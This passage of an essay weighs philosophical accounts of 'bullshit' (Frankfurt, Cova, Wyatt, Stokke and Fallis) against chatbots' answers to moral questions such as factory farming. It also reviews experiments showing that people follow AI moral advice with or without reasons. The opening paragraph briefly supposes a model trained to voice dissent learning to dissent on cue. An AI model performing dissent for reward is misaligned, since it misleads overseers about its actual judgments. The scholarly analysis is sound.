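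The late o3 checkpoint had made little progress by the standard of the promise. The models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice did better, since they behaved well in situations unlike those in their training data. The question about the scarf is a harder standard, and developers partly control whether a model can meet it. One of the extra instructions that produced the best temptation transcripts was to object loudly to rules that seem unjust but leave the final decision to humans. A model can therefore obey its developer and still voice a moral opinion of its own, as civil servants do when they argue against a policy and then carry it out. But if training rewards dissent, a model may learn to dissent on cue. Dissent would be more convincing if the model pointed out a conflict that its developers had missed, such as one between a document's principle against needless cruelty and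 its sample answers recommending the cheapest chicken.

Children also learn from the people they affect. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, and he knows from experience how it feels to be hit. A model is trained on more descriptions of pain than any child will ever hear, but RLHF changes its parameters according to scores that come from people who read its answers. The raters who compare the two replies about the diary know only the father's account, and his daughter can't rate either reply.

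## Judging the answer instead of the speaker

Someone who asks a chatbot whether factory farming is wrong usually has only the answer to go on. She cannot inspect the chatbot's training, and she is unlikely to reword her question twenty times to see whether the answer changes. Some philosophers think the answer is the right thing to judge anyway, because they take bullshit to be a fault in what someone says, whoever or whatever said it. Philosophers call this an output-based account. Frankfurt's account is process-based, because it defines bullshit by how the speech came about.

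### Bullshitters who care about the truth

The shift toward judging the output began with counterexamples to Frankfurt. Thomas Carson described a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support abortion rights. When an interviewer asks whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, she replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. Cova (2024) points out in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* that she cares about saying something true, because she doesn't want to be caught in a falsehood on television. She still seems to be bullshitting, since her answer doesn't tell voters what they wanted to know.

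Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, restate a view from 2017 that handles this case. They treat conversation as a joint inquiry that advances when people answer particular questions. On their view, a bullshitter offers something as an answer without caring whether her evidence suggests that it is a true answer or a false one. The politician cares whether her sentences are true but not whether they answer the question about *Roe*, so she is indifferent to the inquiry.

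Cova thinks this account counts too many people as bullshitters. In his example, Bob has an illness that gives him very good days and very bad ones, and he is so tired of questions about it that he always answers "fine" without thinking. Bob is indifferent to the inquiry about his health, but it would be odd to call him a bullshitter.

Stokke and Fallis have since explored another test. A speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise doesn't believe that it always rains in Chicago, but she tells Tom it does because she wants to sell him an umbrella. She would have said so for the same reason if she had believed it, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation. If the dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was real, so he is only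 lying. The test is close to asking what a chatbot's verdict depends on, but it refers to beliefs and reasons, so anyone who doubts that chatbots have them can't apply it directly.

G. A. Cohen proposed a test for bullshit that doesn't depend on the speaker. He kept Frankfurt's account for everyday bullshit but added a kind he associated with academic writing, which he called "unclarifiable" because making such a text clear produces something no longer recognizable as a version of what it said. He had in mind the French Marxists around Louis Althusser, some of whom he considered honest thinkers. Their claims often had two readings, one true but uninteresting and the other interesting but obviously false, and readers who failed to separate them got the impression that the claim was both interesting and true.

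Moral answers can have this fault too. Suppose a chatbot produces "Factory farming estranges us from the moral fabric of life." A reader who tries to put this plainly might get "Most people never see the animals they eat," which is true and well known, or "Eating factory-farmed meat makes people unable to tell right from wrong," which would be surprising if true. Neither quite matches the original, and learning more about the model would not make the original any clearer.

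Sincere believers are a further problem for process-based accounts. *Bullshit You Can Believe In*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, argues that people who believe a fake news story and pass it on are spreading bullshit even though they mean what they say. Accounts that blame carelessness instead of indifference risk counting too much as bullshit. Cova imagines John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears. If one documentary claims that homeopathy cures cancer and another that it does not work, he is equally careless in repeating either claim. It seems odd to call his correct remark bullshit, and if it is, so is most of what anyone says.

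### Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) argue that these considerations apply especially strongly to chatbots, for three reasons that Wyatt sets out. The first is that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth but still sometimes produce bullshit, which is hard to explain if bullshit comes from indifference to truth. A critic who judges the output can point to faults such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity."

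They also think that comparing chatbots with human bullshitters makes chatbots seem too much like people, who are at least capable of caring about the truth.

Their remaining reason is that an account of chatbot bullshit should count only some outputs as bullshit. In one of Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In another, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both outputs bullshit, though most people would call only the list bullshit.

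Wyatt concedes that none of this is decisive, because a more sophisticated process-based account might do just as well. Fisher's account is already selective, since it doesn't count a model as bullshitting if it checks its answer. Still, selectivity matters to someone reading moral answers, because being told only that everything a chatbot says about right and wrong is bullshit doesn't help her tell which answers are worth her time.

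### The fish and potatoes

Cova's own account starts from a joke by Sebastian Marx, an American comedian who once worked as a waiter in France. Marx recalls a dish called "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree," which was fish and potatoes. The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote it was not indifferent to the truth, since they would never have given that name to venison. An experienced diner can work out what will arrive. A student does much the same on a résumé by describing two months of typing survey results into Excel as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity."

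Cova concludes that bullshit is whatever seems valuable at first but deflates when someone examines it. On his definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone presents it as an interesting contribution to an inquiry, or it appears to be one at first sight.
2. A minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it much less interesting.

An interesting contribution gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to us. A minimally competent inquirer understands the words, can spot obviously bad reasoning, and knows what most people around her know. To look closely, she asks what the claim really means, then uses easily available information to check that it is not trivial and is either true or reasonably supported. Cova sets this standard low so that honest mistakes don't count as bullshit. For example, a scientist's bold hypothesis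 is wrong but not bullshit if a colleague needs years of work to refute it.

Wyatt defines bullshit more simply, as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Faults such as vagueness, triviality and fabrication make this failure more likely. In Wyatt's example, Shane, a New Zealander in Nice, points to a dish on a menu and asks what it is. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence," and Shane gets sardines in oil.

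Wyatt thinks the waiter's remark furthered none of Shane's aims, but this doesn't seem quite right, since "Prince of the Seas" would have been a useful warning if Shane were allergic to fish. Almost any relevant truth helps with something, so the definition may exclude a lot of bullshit. It may also wrongly include honest failures, because a careful answer that turns out to be wrong can fail to advance an inquiry, and Wyatt sets no limit like Cova's on how much work it should take to find the fault.

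### Three answers about factory farming

Suppose a user asks whether factory farming is wrong and gets one of these answers:

- **A survey:** "People disagree. Some point to animal suffering, and others to cheap food and farmers' livelihoods. It depends on your values."
- **A bare verdict:** "Yes, factory farming is deeply wrong."
- **An argument:** "I think it's wrong. Many farms keep sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. Most of us would be appalled to see a dog kept like that, and I can't see what difference between the animals would justify it."

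On Cova's definition, the survey is dull but not bullshit, because it is neither presented as an interesting contribution nor appears to be one. A critic might count "some" and "others" as weasel words, but using them does not make an answer bullshit on this definition. If the answer opened with "This profound question lies at the intersection of ethics, ecology and culture," it would probably be bullshit, because the opening would make it sound interesting, and a reader who removed the opening would find the same dull survey.

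The bare verdict is harder to classify. It answers an important question forcefully enough to sound conclusive. A minimally competent inquirer would easily understand it and could quickly find serious arguments for it, though the answer contains none. Cova defines bullshit as a property of claims, and philosophers have defended this claim at length, so it is hard to call it bullshit. The word "deeply" is more suspect, because it suggests that somebody has looked into the question.

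The inquirer can check the argument by looking up how common such crates are and considering whether pigs and dogs differ in any way that matters here. The answer would lose its force if the claim about crates turned out to be invented. But if the claim holds up, the answer isn't bullshit, even if she rejects its conclusion.

To apply Wyatt's definition, we need to know what the user's inquiry is for. One aim of moral inquiry is to reach the right verdict, and another may be to understand why it is right. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) see something odd about believing that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. They cite philosophers who argue that such deference limits a person's moral growth, even when the advice is correct. But a school cook who has to place an order by noon may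 just need the right verdict, and a teenager starting an essay may only want to know what the dispute is about.

| Aim | Survey | Bare verdict | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what people disagree about | Helps | Does not help | Helps with one side |
| Reach the right verdict | Helps if it mentions something the reader had missed | Helps only if it is right and the reader accepts it | Helps if the argument holds up |
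| Understand why the verdict is right | Helps a little | Does not help | Helps if the argument holds up |
| Decide what to buy | Rarely helps | Helps only if it is right and the reader accepts it | Helps if it covers the meat on sale |

The survey is therefore useful to the teenager, but it may be bullshit to someone who already knows both sides and wants help choosing between them. To her, it is much like the politician's answer about *Roe*. So developers who train models to give neutral answers risk producing a different kind of bullshit.

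The definition is hard to apply for a reader who wants only the right verdict. A bare verdict that factory farming is wrong helps her only if it is correct, so she can't tell whether the answer is bullshit until she has settled the moral question she was asking about. The problem is smaller if she also wants to understand the issue, because a bare verdict explains nothing, whether or not it is correct.

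Cova discusses someone who comforts a critically injured person by saying that help is on its way, with no idea whether it is. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein denies that this is bullshit, but Cova's definition implies that it is. A chatbot may likewise comfort the father who read his daughter's diary by telling him that any parent would understand. The comfort is a real benefit, but the reply doesn't help him find out whether he did wrong. If that was his question, Wyatt's definition counts the reply as bullshit too.

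### Has the subject changed?

Frankfurt's complaint was about the bullshitter. In a passage that Language Log quotes, he writes that the motive behind such speech "is unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are." A critic could therefore say that Cova and Wyatt have applied Frankfurt's word to a different nuisance, pompous or useless talk. Frankfurt thought that a perfect counterfeit was still a counterfeit. If a chatbot produced a sound argument about farming pigs by a process that took no account of whether farming them is wrong, neither output-based definition would classify the argument as bullshit.

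Cova replies that his account better explains why bullshit threatens truth. If bullshit is defined by the speaker's indifference to truth, it is only a symptom of that indifference, which does the damage. He thinks bullshit can also cause indifference. People enjoy it only as long as nobody looks closely, so they have a reason not to look and to resent anyone who does. An elegant paragraph on the moral complexity of farming might have this effect on a reader who doesn't want to give up meat.

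He also thinks indifference is a poor explanation of how bullshit spreads. Professors who despise exaggeration write glowing letters of reference anyway, because their students would lose out on jobs with plain ones. Chatbot developers may be under similar pressure if users prefer impressive answers.

Cova still takes the speaker into account. He defines *bullshitting*, as opposed to bullshit, by what the speaker is doing. A bullshitter cares more about the general impression she makes than about getting anyone to believe a particular claim, and she knows that nothing she has offered supports that impression. In one of his examples, a public figure condemns people for breaking a moral norm. The condemnations are reasonable, but the speaker never cared about the norm and only wanted to look good. The speaker was therefore bullshitting, even though none of the statements was bullshit. This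 is the closest human case to a chatbot that says "I think it's wrong" without having an opinion, except that the public figure knows what they are doing.

Wyatt drops the knowledge requirement. For him, anything is bullshitting while it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A chatbot could then be bullshitting when it answers questions about care homes but not when it does arithmetic. Researchers could test this by sampling its answers and counting the ones that are bullshit, if they could agree on which ones those were.

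How much Frankfurt's question still matters depends on how the reader plans to use the answer. A reader with time to examine it can look for faults without knowing where it came from. She needs to know what produced it if she can't check it or plans to ask again. Similarly, a dinner guest can safely eat wild mushrooms that an expert has checked, whoever picked them, but would be foolish to keep accepting mushrooms from a picker who guesses.

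### Checking for oneself

Landes thinks people can learn from a chatbot's bullshit, but not in the way they learn from a lie. Suppose a friend wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, anyone who knows this can infer that he slept longer. But if he picked three only because it sounded low, his answer has no connection to the truth, so nobody can infer anything from it.

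A listener who hears bullshit can look into the matter herself, as Landes's companion did with the Monet, if it lies within what Landes calls her "epistemic reach." This covers whatever she could find out for herself, given enough motivation, time and effort. Landes could learn whether his neighbor's horses are grazing by looking out of the window, and he could learn enough physics to run experiments if he trained for years. He counts moral questions as within reach too.

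A reader can think through the comparison of pigs with dogs on her own. She will probably have to rely on someone else for the claim about crates, but she can choose a better source than the chatbot. In personal matters she may be able to find out more than the model can, since a daughter considering a care home for her mother can ask her what she is afraid of.

Landes compares moral arguments with computer code, which people can also check for themselves. But faulty code usually fails when someone runs it, and there is no similar test for a moral argument. A reader who has eaten bacon all her life may find an argument about pigs weak partly because she wants it to be. Landes also warns that people who rely too heavily on chatbots may lose skills, and the skill of judging arguments could be one of them.

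### Do people check?

Landes's argument shows what a careful reader could do. To find out how much the reasons affect people's judgments in practice, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 participants the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing him would be right, each participant read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had generated the advice in December 2022, when it still took sides on such questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with the argument for it, while others saw a version with the argument deleted. The researchers also told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table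 shows the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Stated source | Advice | With the argument | Without the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | For | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | For | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Against | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points, while the differences between advice with and without an argument were small and not statistically significant. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but they were no more likely to follow it.

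Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take any advice they can get because it offers an easy way out of a painful dilemma, and then find reasons to think it was good. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did those who followed the same advice from the moral advisor, although they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. This explanation is plausible but not established, because only people who had followed the advice gave these ratings, and the two groups of followers may have differed. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version, says only that advice "might" offer an easy way out. The experiment also had no group that judged the case without advice, so it can't show how much either recommendation changed people's judgments.

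Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts instead. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers they could get $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o favoring either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy." People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read generous advice. The advice had about the same effect whichever source the researchers named, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

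In the second study, 490 people first chatted with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. The useless version told one participant who asked how to deal with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. But when AdviceAI then appeared to give ordinary advice about the laptop or a used car, the researchers found no evidence that its earlier performance affected how far people's opinions moved.

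The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. Some people saw the same reasons as before, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others saw no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral retelling of the dilemma that made the advice about as long. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel unappreciated if they sell for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted the second effect and interpret it with caution. The original reasons did not persuade people significantly more than no reasons.

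Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's recommendation as long as the advice "seems good enough." Consistent with this, Wolff found in four dissertation studies that moral advice from AI and from humans was about equally persuasive, and concluded that people use AI advice to save effort. People may not notice that they are doing so. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants in the earlier experiment on ChatGPT's inconsistent advice denied that the advice had influenced them.

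But the third study does not show that reasons have no effect. The groups with good reasons and no reasons moved by 8.4 points on average, so the group with good reasons must have moved by about 10. With roughly 220 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of three points. The recommendation without reasons also mentioned the main reason, since it advised people to "sell the laptop for more money." Anyone can work out that an extra $100 would be useful, so some participants may have supplied the missing argument themselves. That would be harder with a less familiar conclusion, such as that eating eggs is worse than eating beef.

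Even so, the retelling of the dilemma is a good example of what Cova means by bullshit. It looks like an argument, but anyone who asks what support it adds will find none. Yet it worked about as well as real reasons, or not much worse. If readers generally respond this way, a chatbot can give them a checkable argument about factory farming and still persuade them mostly by stating its verdict. They would then be relying on the process that produced the verdict, and Frankfurt's charge is about that process.

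Absurd reasons are easy to spot, so people who rejected them showed only that they were reading. A harder test would use a flaw that takes a moment's thought to find. For example, AdviceAI could recommend selling the laptop online and give as its reason that the uncle has not yet agreed on a price. The story says he has, but someone who asked only whether the advice seemed good enough would probably miss this and sell the laptop.
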